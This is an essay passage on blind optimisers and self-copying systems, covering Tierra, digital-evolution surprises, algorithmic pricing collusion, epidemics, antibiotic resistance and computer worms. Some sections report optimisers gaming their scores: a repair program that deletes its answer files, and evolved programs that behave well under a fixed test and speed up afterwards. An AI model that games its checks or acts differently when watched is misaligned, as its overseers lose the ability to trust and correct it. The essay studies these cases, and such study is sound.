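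However, an average can hide a few severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) damaged a small language model 500 times, each time flipping about three in every 10,000 bits in its main weights. They then measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between when it predicts text, so higher is worse. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

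Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses to single bit flips, and the other flips in those runs weren't needed to cause a collapse. In these cases, the damaged weight multiplied one unusually strong signal inside the model. That signal reached a strength of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed below 0.2, so an error in that weight was amplified at least 30 times more than the same error in a weight multiplying a typical neighbour.

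These figures give a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping in any run. If each collapse came from a single critical bit, the 5.2% failure rate implies that the model had about 180 of them, out of roughly 680 million. A process that flipped one bit at a time, checked the result and flipped the bit back would find a critical bit after about four million tries on average. This is slower than choosing the bits intelligently, but an ordinary computer could easily do it. As with the image classifiers, though, the process would need a score after each try, and nothing scores the result when a stray particle flips a bit.

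### Networks with hubs

Critical parts are easier to see in a network. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. Every point in the first kind had roughly the same number of links, while the second had a handful of hubs with very many links and most of its points had only a few. They removed points either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the points that remained.

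In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the points at random had no effect on the average distance between points, because nearly all of those removed had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the distance, and removing about 18% broke the network into small pieces. In the network without hubs, distances rose steadily and by similar amounts whether the researchers removed points at random or removed the best-connected ones first, and the network broke apart once about 28% of the points were gone.

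They then ran the same test on a map of the real internet, which at the time consisted of 6,209 separately run networks. Randomly removing 2.5% of these, several times the actual failure rate of internet routers (about 0.33%), did not change the average distance. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing the best-connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 networks, broke the mapped internet apart. A sample of 325,729 web pages behaved similarly. It survived high rates of random loss but fell apart when the researchers removed the 6.7% of pages with the most outgoing links.

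Random failures could do the same damage as an attack only if many hubs failed at once. If 2.5% of the points fail at random, there is a 12% chance that at least one of the five largest hubs fails and about a one in 100 million chance that all five do.

The hubs also make the network efficient, giving it shorter average distances than the artificial network with the same number of links but no hubs. As in highly optimized tolerance, good performance under normal conditions comes with weakness under others, although nobody tuned these artificial networks to withstand failures.

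A map of links doesn't show how much traffic each link can carry, or whether operators could reroute traffic or repair a hub before the next one failed. Removing points from the map could therefore overstate the damage from attacks, but it may also understate the damage from random failures. In a power grid, current from a failed line shifts to other lines, which can then overload and fail as well, so one random fault can spread in a way this method doesn't capture.

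Damage that spreads along links can also reach hubs without being aimed at them. A point picked at random will probably have few links, but someone who picks a link at random and follows it to one end is 100 times as likely to arrive at a particular point with 100 links as at a particular point with only one. A disease or a computer worm that spreads through contacts therefore tends to reach hubs early.

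### A few parts that matter a lot

In all these systems, most random changes do little or no harm and very few help. Collapse usually requires either targeted damage or an unlucky hit on a critical part. Dengue is the closest to an exception, since about one mutation in ten is lethal. Viral genomes consist mostly of instructions for proteins, so they have few places where a random error is harmless.

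When a system has only a few critical parts, the average loss is a poor guide to what will happen in any one run, because it combines many runs in which nothing changes with a few in which everything fails.

It therefore matters whether the same damage reaches many systems at once. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of Liu and Chen's model, and each suffers its own random damage at the rate they tested. About five copies will collapse, and the company can replace them while the rest keep working. If the damage instead occurs in a master file before it is copied, the expected number of failures is still about five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 copies fail together.

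## Laboratory experiments with simple optimisers

Random damage does not push a system toward any particular outcome, because nothing scores the results and keeps the rare useful change. Since about 1990, researchers have built small artificial worlds that keep useful changes, and have recorded what trial and error finds in them. In some, computer programs mutate and compete, and in others, pricing programs learn how much to charge.

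### Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray built one of the first of these worlds, a simulated computer called Tierra with room for about 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Each copy got short turns on a simulated processor. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Copying was slightly unreliable, so new variants kept appearing. Ray set no goal, but selection favoured any change that helped a program get more processor time and memory, because such programs left more copies.

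Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Tierra's programs use short patterns as markers, including one for the start of the copying routine and another for the end of the program. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces how flipping a single bit can turn the first marker into the second. The altered program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. Tierra stops programs from writing in each other's memory but lets them read and run each other's code, so the offspring use a neighbour's copying routine. They need less processor time to reproduce because they have less to copy.

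A blind process could easily find this step. The original program has 400 bits. At Ray's error rates, a copying error will hit one particular bit about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies, or once every 4 to 10 million instructions. This is close to what Ray observed. Other errors can have the same effect.

An arms race followed. Some programs with 79 instructions resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Then "hyper-parasites" appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine stored the hyper-parasite's location and size in the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and 27-instruction cheats then settled between them and captured their processors. The whole sequence took about a billion executed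 instructions.

The hyper-parasite came close to seizing power, since it gained lasting control of a resource that another program was using. This took no foresight, but every stage of the arms race brought an immediate gain, and Ray's rules already allowed programs to run each other's code.

No program escaped from Tierra, but this is only weak evidence that evolving programs could not escape from other systems. Ray had chosen a simulated computer partly for safety, because he feared that programs evolving in a real machine's language might become viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data to the real computer, so they had no way to escape, and nothing in the simulation rewarded attempts to do so.

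Ray also suspected that real machine code was too brittle to evolve, since almost any mutation would break it. Later evidence suggests that he was too pessimistic. Schulte and colleagues found that ordinary software still passed its tests after more than a third of random edits, although these edits rearranged existing code and didn't flip bits. In Tierra's more forgiving language, one program evolved "loop unrolling", a technique human programmers use to save time by doing several pieces of work between checks. Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, reported that the smallest self-copier had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original.

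### Faults that score well

Most experiments in digital evolution have a goal. The researcher writes a formula that scores each variant, and the best scorers leave the most offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which the results surprised the researchers, often because a variant scored well without doing what they wanted.

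In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One student's entry, a neural network that had evolved by playing, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Gordon Worley was probably recalling this program when he proposed the 0-optimizer.

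Another case did damage outside the task. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, scored each variant by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare and gave every variant full marks. The deletion was an accident rather than a strategy built up over generations, because all the variants benefited equally and selection did not favour the one responsible. That variant could delete the files only because the researchers had let it run with permission to do so.

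The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two signals of different frequencies. When he switched off components that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit worked less well, apparently because it depended on subtle electromagnetic effects between them. A designer working from a circuit diagram would never have considered these effects. The experiment shows that blind search can find solutions that rely on things nobody has put in a model. However, the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

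Such a fault could be deadly if people trusted the score. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously quickly. They applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt found the error because he had expected the problem to be hard. If he had missed it and the software had been used on a real ship, the error would have shown up at the first landing.

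One result from these experiments also runs against the idea that optimisers tend to keep their options open. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, evolution turned mutation off. Lineages that mutate less suffer less damage in the short run, but a population without mutations can't improve. A planner might have accepted the short-term damage in order to keep improving. Lehman and colleagues note that the problem disappears when selection doesn't reward only immediate gains.

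These cases were picked from 90 submissions, and nobody would have submitted an uneventful experiment, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such cases occur. It is better evidence about what kinds of exploit blind search can find. Most of the exploits used a gap that was already there, and the score rose as soon as a variant found it.

### Self-copiers from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise without anyone writing it. They started a simulation with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In each round they joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, and the simulation did not score the results.

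In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. In a version of the programming language Forth, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor that the researchers simulated. But they never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. When the researchers added a handwritten self-copier to the SUBLEQ soup, it often spread quickly, so the obstacle was producing the first one.

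Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify each other. In 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, self-copiers took over the soup only 3 times, which suggested that the random starting programs rarely included one. Turning off random mutations made little difference.

Two of these researchers and three colleagues have since revised this conclusion. The earlier experiment detected self-copiers only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs by running each with random partners through five generations and checking how much of it survived. This let them count self-copiers that died out before spreading. They then compared the soup with generating programs at random.

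| Source of the programs | Average number tested to find a self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra byte value that helps to align the copy | 94,000 |

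Purely random search found self-copying programs more slowly than the soup did, but random search with a better mixture of bytes was much faster. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes an older finding that fits this result. The computer scientist John Koza discovered self-copying programs in another language by random search.

The table also shows that the first self-copier takes little optimisation. One success in 29 million corresponds to about 25 bits of optimisation, and the best mixture of bytes reduces this to about 17. The shortest self-copier that the researchers could write in a variant of SUBLEQ was 25 bytes long, which would take 200 bits if every byte had to be exactly right. Other versions would probably work too, which would lower that figure, but the difference helps to explain why chance produced a self-copier in one language and not in the other.

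Once a self-copier appears, it can spread only by overwriting other programs, so its spread depends on how programs interact. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the programs from combining copied pieces beyond a certain limit, self-copiers still appeared but didn't take over. The speed of a takeover also depends on which programs can reach each other. In the 2024 experiments, a self-copier in a well-mixed soup could take over in a number of rounds that grew only with the logarithm of the population. When programs could reach only their near neighbours on a grid, the time grew with the width of the grid.

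Even a self-copier that filled the whole soup had no effect on anything outside it, because the language has no instruction that acts beyond the pair of programs being run. The experiments show that self-copying can arise easily in a suitable language, but they give no evidence about whether a self-copier could spread from one kind of environment to another.

### How Q-learning works

Evolution needs a population, but a single program can also learn by trial and error. Q-learning is a standard method for this. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, *s*, and a column for every action, *a*. Each entry, Q(s, a), is its current estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each action, the program updates one entry:

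new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate, α, determines how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor, δ, determines how much future profit counts.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and a shop's program has an entry of 6.0 for cutting its price. It cuts the price and earns a profit of 0.4, compared with its usual 0.3. If the best entry for the next situation is also 6.0, the new value is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 5.7), or about 6.02, so cutting the price now looks slightly better. But suppose a rival has usually responded to cuts with cuts of its own, so that the best entry for the next situation is only 5.5. The new value is then about 5.94, so cutting the price looks slightly worse than before, even though it raised that day's profit.

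The program has only stored the average consequences of what happened before, without predicting what the rival will do, so it is a blind optimiser. Unlike the simplest kind, it can pass the value of a later reward back to the steps that led there. This makes it easier to retain a step that brings no immediate reward, but the program still has to reach the later reward by chance the first time.

For that reason, a Q-learning program, like the bandit learner, must sometimes choose an action at random instead of the one with the highest entry. It usually makes many random choices at first and fewer over time.

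### Two pricing programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The firms sold similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to make, and customers could choose to buy neither. The competitive price, at which each firm is charging its best price given the other's, was about 1.47. A monopoly controlling both firms would charge about 1.9.

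In each period, both programs chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, each table had 3,375 entries. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody told them anything about the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, ending each session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

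They measured success by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across the settings tested, the gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the version studied most closely. When both firms in that version settled on the same price, it was typically around 1.8, or 22% above the competitive level. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

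Economists count high prices as collusion only if some scheme rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price. For instance, it went from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The temporary price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

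Two further tests support this explanation. When the programs had no record of past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Reducing the weight the programs gave to future profits also removed most of the gain.

Learning was very slow, taking about 850,000 periods at a middle setting, or 16 years if prices changed every ten minutes and over 2,000 years if they changed daily. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, and that they had deliberately chosen slow learners. But one would also expect a delay because a firm that raises its price alone loses customers, and the increase is profitable only when its rival's price is high too.

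### Punishment or poor exploration

Other economists think these programs charge high prices because they haven't learned properly. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication in the algorithm, according to *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026). A program that hasn't tried undercutting its rival often enough, or at the right time, may never learn that doing so is profitable.

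Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner's review of the dispute, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports several findings that favour this view. One group found no collusion between Q-learning programs that explored enough. Another found that collusion learned in one simulated market broke down when the programs moved to a different one. In a third study, prices were high even though the programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't have been punishing one another. The review also reports little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices.

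But poor exploration doesn't easily explain the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues checked how much each program could have gained by switching to the best possible reply to its rival. In their main version, the programs earned on average only 0.2% less than they would have with that reply, and in about half of the sessions neither program could have done better. More exploration also tended to raise profits over the range they tested, although too much lowered them. Their programs responded to price cuts in a way that made cutting unprofitable. The later studies show that high prices can also arise without such responses.

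The remedy for high prices depends on their cause, though customers pay the same either way. Better software should bring prices down if they are high because the programs learn badly, but it could keep them high if the cause is effective punishment.

Chica and colleagues proved that bad learning alone can keep prices high. In their model, firms experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest entry in a table of learned values. If every entry starts at zero and all the firms happen to choose the same high price in every experimental period, the entry for that price becomes positive while the others stay at zero. When the experiments stop, the firms keep charging that price for ever. Because they haven't tried undercutting, they don't learn that it would be more profitable.

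The proof's lower limit on the probability of this can be extremely small. If two firms chose among 15 prices with equal probability, the chance of both choosing one particular price ten times running would be about 1 in 3 × 10²³. The true probability is higher, because the paper's method of experimenting increasingly favours prices that have already earned a profit. Other sequences of choices can also lead to high prices. Still, the proof shows only that firms can get stuck, not that they usually do. Firms can also get stuck at the competitive price by the same argument, so poor exploration doesn't always hurt customers.

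### High prices without threats

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a line to their own past prices and sales, calculate which price would bring in the most money, charge it, and repeat. This is technically planning, because it uses a model to predict the result of each price, but the model is a straight line that leaves out the firm's competitors. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) proved that this omission can push prices up to the monopoly level without threats, punishment or communication.

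A small example shows how. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each one's sales follow this rule:

sales = 30 − 3 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 7.50. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses 3 sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 2 if its rival also raises its price by 1. If the two prices have always moved together, sales in each program's data fall by 2 for every price rise of 1, so the program fits the line *sales = 30 − 2 × price*. On that line, the price that brings in the most money is 7.50, the monopoly price.

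Each firm would earn about 4% more by cutting its price to 6.25 while its rival stayed at 7.50. But its fitted line predicts that the cut would lose money, so the firm doesn't try it.

Prices can move together without any coordination. In Baek and colleagues' model, each firm begins by trying random prices independently of the others. If the firms all start with fairly similar prices on the same side of the competitive level, their programs adjust in the same direction. This shared movement makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are, and the bias persists as the programs continue to learn. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of average starting prices lead to this outcome. Even when the firms start elsewhere, a second round of experiments starting from their final prices would usually push prices above the competitive level.

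In the simplest case, both firms start with the same average price and vary it very little. If that price is below the competitive level or above the monopoly level, they end up at the monopoly price. If it is in between, it stays where it started. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations based on Boston's rental market, where the products differed and the firms had less time to learn.

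Continued experimentation seems to correct this problem too. Baek and colleagues cite two other studies of firms that used the same kind of model but kept making small, independent random changes to their prices. Those firms returned to the competitive price unless something else linked their behaviour. The random changes break the link between the firms' prices, so each program can estimate how customers respond to its own price alone.

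### When someone responds

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to stop the optimiser. In one exception, described in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study self-copying programs without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

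Speeds stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test and sped up afterwards. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs then evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that made them faster, and a program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria succeeded when he measured speed in the normal environment and deleted any program that was faster than its ancestors.

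A blind process can therefore produce something that behaves well under test and differently elsewhere. This resembles a planner's deception, but the behaviour evolved only because Ofria's test had repeatedly deleted the programs that lacked it. A single test could not have selected for it, so a routine inspection that never changes is much more vulnerable than a one-off test.

Ofria succeeded after three attempts, but he could pause the simulation, examine any program and rewrite the rules, and the delay did no harm beyond the lost time. People facing a blind optimiser in a real market or hospital don't have these advantages.

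The pricing experiments include no human opponents. High prices that persist only because nobody has tried undercutting should be easy to break, since a rival who notices can profit by charging less. Chica and colleagues prove that firms that keep charging a high price, with no punishment for cuts, are not normally in equilibrium. Once the programs studied by Calvano and colleagues had finished learning, though, even a very clever rival could gain little by departing from the high price, so competition alone might not bring it down.

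The programs have no power to resist being switched off. Their owners could replace them at any time, but the high prices give the owners little reason to. Regulators would then have to act, but Calvano and colleagues note that competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these programs never made one.

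## The record of things that copy themselves

Things that copy themselves are the strongest historical evidence that serious harm needs no intelligence, because they have killed hundreds of millions of people without understanding anything. The owner of a pricing program can switch it off because it stays on the computers where they installed it, but a plague bacterium or a computer worm makes more of itself, so getting rid of one copy leaves the others.

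### The growth threshold

Whether a self-copier spreads depends on how many successors an average copy makes before something removes it. Epidemiologists call this number R. After *n* generations, one copy has Rⁿ descendants on average. After 100 generations, that is about 14,000 if R is 1.1, but if R is 0.9 the line has almost certainly died out.

Above the threshold of 1, growth is exponential. If the number of copies starts at one and doubles every day, it passes a billion in 30 days, whereas a system that develops one random fault a day has 30 faults by then.

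Self-copiers are therefore harder to control through repair than random damage is. Undoing even a small share of random damage in each period keeps it in check, but controlling a self-copier requires removing a large enough share of the copies to bring R down to 1 or less. The table starts with a single copy that doubles every day.

| Share of copies removed each day | Average number after 30 days |
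|---|---|
| None | 1.07 billion |
| 10% | 45 million |
| 40% | about 240 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | about 0.001 |

Removing 10% a day delays the billionth copy by only about five days.

Whether a cleanup succeeds can depend on when it starts. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and a team can remove 1,000 a day. If the team starts on day 10, when there are 1,024 copies, it finishes the next day. If it starts on day 11, when there are 2,048, it removes 1,000, but the rest double to 2,096 and the outbreak keeps growing.

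No self-copier can grow like this for ever, because it uses up whatever it grows on, but an epidemic can still infect most of a population before it ends. In the simplest model of an epidemic, R is proportional to the share of people still susceptible. A disease that starts with an R of 2 begins to decline once half the population has caught it. But the people infectious at that point go on to infect others, and about 80% of the population eventually catches it. With a starting R of 3, about 94% do.

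### Epidemics

The plague bacterium reached Europe in 1347 and caused the Black Death. Historians estimate that it killed between about a third and 60% of Europe's population over the next few years. The highest estimate, Ole Benedictow's, is about 50 million people. Historians extrapolate these figures from places with good records. In 2022, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues checked them against fossil pollen from 261 sites, reasoning that fields turn back into pasture and forest where many farmers die. They found this pattern in Scandinavia and central Italy, among other places, but farming held steady or expanded in much of eastern Europe. The true share may therefore be near a third, which would still mean more than 20 million deaths.

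Plague lives mainly in rodents and their fleas, so it could run out of susceptible people in one town and still return years later. It kept coming back to Europe for more than three centuries. Nobody knew that bacteria caused it, but people could see that it travelled. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from plague areas wait 30 days before entering the city. Such a wait lowers R, the average number of people each case infects.

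COVID-19 met a much faster response but still killed millions of people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the 5.4 million that countries had reported. Excess deaths are those above the normal number, so they include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. People often passed the virus on before they felt ill, which made it hard to stop. Vaccines arrived within a year, and Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented almost 20 million deaths in its first year. But the virus kept changing, and by the end of 2021 the Omicron variant was infecting many people who had already been vaccinated or infected, although most of them still had good protection against severe illness.

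Sometimes an organism's own trade-off between deadliness and spread limits the damage. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it, often before they could pass it on to many others. Within a few years, strains that killed 70–95% had become the most common, because their victims stayed infectious for longer. The rabbits also evolved resistance. At one site, a strain that had killed about 90% of wild rabbits killed only about a quarter of those born after seven outbreaks.

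The virus in this case kills 70% of its hosts, yet people often cite it to show that diseases become mild with time. Selection favours milder strains only when killing the host reduces transmission. COVID-19 spreads mostly before patients become seriously ill, so a deadlier variant would spread almost as well.

### Frogs, weeds and islands

A disease that infects only one species should fade before it kills the last member, because the survivors become too few to keep infecting one another. A disease with other hosts can keep spreading. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and species that tolerate it keep passing it to species that don't, however rare the vulnerable species become.

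Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked the chytrid fungus to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are probably extinct. Only 12% of the 501 showed signs of recovery. Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that they couldn't reproduce the analysis, and that for many species the evidence didn't show that the fungus had caused the decline. Scheele's team defended its count. The total is uncertain, but some individual cases are clear. Biologists had been monitoring frogs at El Copé in Panama for several years when the fungus arrived in 2004, and they saw mass deaths within months.

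The fungus travelled with the trade in live animals, and people have moved many other species in similar ways. In 2023 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, reported that people have introduced more than 37,000 species to regions where they don't naturally live. Over 3,500 of them do harm. These harmful species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. IPBES put their cost at more than $423 billion in 2019.

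So fewer than one introduced species in ten does recorded harm, but those few are enough to cause serious harm by the economic standard. Some of them, such as rats and cats, have brains and can learn. Species without brains are better evidence about blind processes, and the most widespread invasive species in the world is one of these, a floating plant called water hyacinth. Many invaders do well because they have left their usual predators and diseases behind, which raises R without any change in the organism.

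People control invasive species best where the territory is small. IPBES counted about 1,550 attempts to eradicate them on islands, and 88% succeeded. On a continent, people can usually only slow the spread.

### The Great Oxidation

The biggest change that self-copiers have made to the planet began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from cyanobacteria started to build up in the air. These microbes live on sunlight and release oxygen as waste, which iron in the sea and volcanic gases had absorbed until then. Selection favoured cyanobacteria because sunlight and water were plentiful. Their oxygen harmed other microbes, but that harm did not make cyanobacteria less successful at copying themselves, so selection did not curb it.

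Geologists are confident that oxygen rose, because a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air contains almost no oxygen disappears from the rocks at about this time. The evidence for what the oxygen killed is much weaker. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that live without it, and Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote in 1986 of an "oxygen holocaust". But microbes leave few recognisable fossils, so nobody can count the species that vanished. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts.

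Hodgskiss and colleagues (2019) inferred from sulphate minerals in northern Canada that the growth of photosynthetic life fell by more than 80% at the end of the Great Oxidation, roughly two billion years ago. They attribute the fall to a shortage of nutrients such as phosphorus, not to oxygen poisoning. Some geologists also think that oxygen set off an ice age by destroying the methane that had kept the planet warm, but the dates are too uncertain to settle this. Mass death from oxygen is a reasonable inference from chemistry, but no fossil record confirms it.

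The supply of nutrients limited the growth of cyanobacteria. Other organisms, including the ancestors of all animals, evolved ways to use the oxygen that cyanobacteria produced, so the change that was disastrous for some microbes also made human life possible.

### Resistance without foresight

Bacteria can become resistant to a threat, such as a drug, before they encounter it. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this in 1943 using a virus that kills bacteria. They grew many separate cultures from a few bacteria each, then exposed every culture to the virus. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a handful had very many because a chance mutation had occurred early, before exposure, and passed to many descendants.

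Suppose an infection consists of 10 billion bacteria, and one in a billion carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. Treatment leaves about ten cells alive. Thirty doublings later there are 10 billion again, all resistant. Most treatments still work, partly because the immune system often kills the last few cells.

If doctors give a second drug at the same time, and surviving each drug takes a separate mutation, only one cell in 10¹⁸ has both mutations, so about one infection in 100 million contains such a cell. This is a main reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together. Giving the drugs one after the other would select for each mutation separately, and blind search easily finds improvements that can be made one step at a time. This calculation underestimates the risk for some bacteria, though, because they can pass one another rings of DNA that carry resistance to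 several drugs at once. Many of these resistance genes are ancient, since soil microbes were making antibiotics long before people did.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 4.71 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if nobody had caught a resistant infection, and 1.14 million fewer if the same people had caught the same infections but drugs had worked on them. The smaller figure is the better measure of the deaths that resistance itself added. Both figures come from statistical models that fill in estimates for countries with no data.

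The same study forecasts 1.91 million deaths from resistance in 2050, far below the 10 million a year that an influential review predicted in 2016. The total from 2025 to 2050 would be 39 million, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). Part of the increase reflects an ageing population, since people aged 70 or over account for about two-thirds of the deaths forecast for 2050 and there will be many more of them. But La Nouvelle Tribune reports that resistance itself has also risen since 2018, by 5–15% a year in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the WHO tracks.

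A mutation that blocks a drug often slows the cell's growth too. Resistant strains can then become less common when doctors stop using the drug, although further mutations sometimes remove this disadvantage. Human efforts have done more to limit the harm. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, which Naghavi and colleagues credit to preventing infections. Vaccines and clean water lower R for resistant and vulnerable bacteria alike, so neither does much to favour the resistant ones.

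They also estimate that better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, while new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11 million. Much of the work on care and access has not been done. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that only 42 countries fund, carry out and monitor a plan against resistance (*Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*).

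### Territory without power over people

Many of these organisms have gained territory and resources, and some have kept them even when people tried hard to take them back. Water hyacinth grows back over lakes that people have cleared, and resistant bacteria persist in hospitals despite determined efforts to remove them. Such persistence meets only part of the definition of power over people.

But things that copy themselves gain only the space and resources that their own growth takes up. Water hyacinth can cover a lake, but it can't use the lake to obtain anything else, and covering one lake doesn't stop people from protecting the next. Resistant bacteria can influence a surgeon's decision by leading the surgeon to postpone an operation, but they don't steer the decision towards any result or respond to what the surgeon plans to do next.

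People can therefore look for a weakness that no available mutation repairs. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. It infected only humans, the vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and no variant that escaped the vaccine ever spread. Vaccination teams traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one until, everywhere, each case led to fewer than one new case on average. The last natural case was in 1977.

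Malaria has survived many efforts to wipe it out, partly because the parasite has evolved resistance to one drug after another and the mosquitoes that carry it have evolved resistance to insecticides. People have still eliminated it from many countries, often by draining the water where mosquitoes bred. Where it persists, poverty and weak health services are much of the reason. A blind process can survive for centuries where people lack the money or attention to stop it, but it can't deliberately keep them in that position.

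### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Its designer may be clever, but the worm itself normally follows a fixed rule and so is not a blind optimiser.

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. It contained no instructions to destroy anything. Before installing itself on a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. According to the court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he underestimated how often each machine would be checked. The worm had no way to correct this mistake, so a machine that 70 copies tried to enter would end up with about ten extra ones. Computers across the United States slowed to a halt. The worm is usually estimated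 to have reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, although this figure began as a guess.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 was far smaller and faster. It was 376 bytes long and sent copies of itself to random addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer's own traffic clogged the network and slowed its spread, so it took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines. It disrupted cash machines and airline flights. That was too little time for anyone to organise a defence, although a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

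Recent worms spread through the free packages that programmers download from public libraries such as npm, so a worm in one package can reach everyone who installs it. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a worm that first appeared in September 2025. It steals the credentials that a programmer uses to publish packages, adds itself to every package those credentials can reach, and publishes them again. People adapted the worm between outbreaks. By May 2026 the attackers had found a new way in, but the copying routine was the same.

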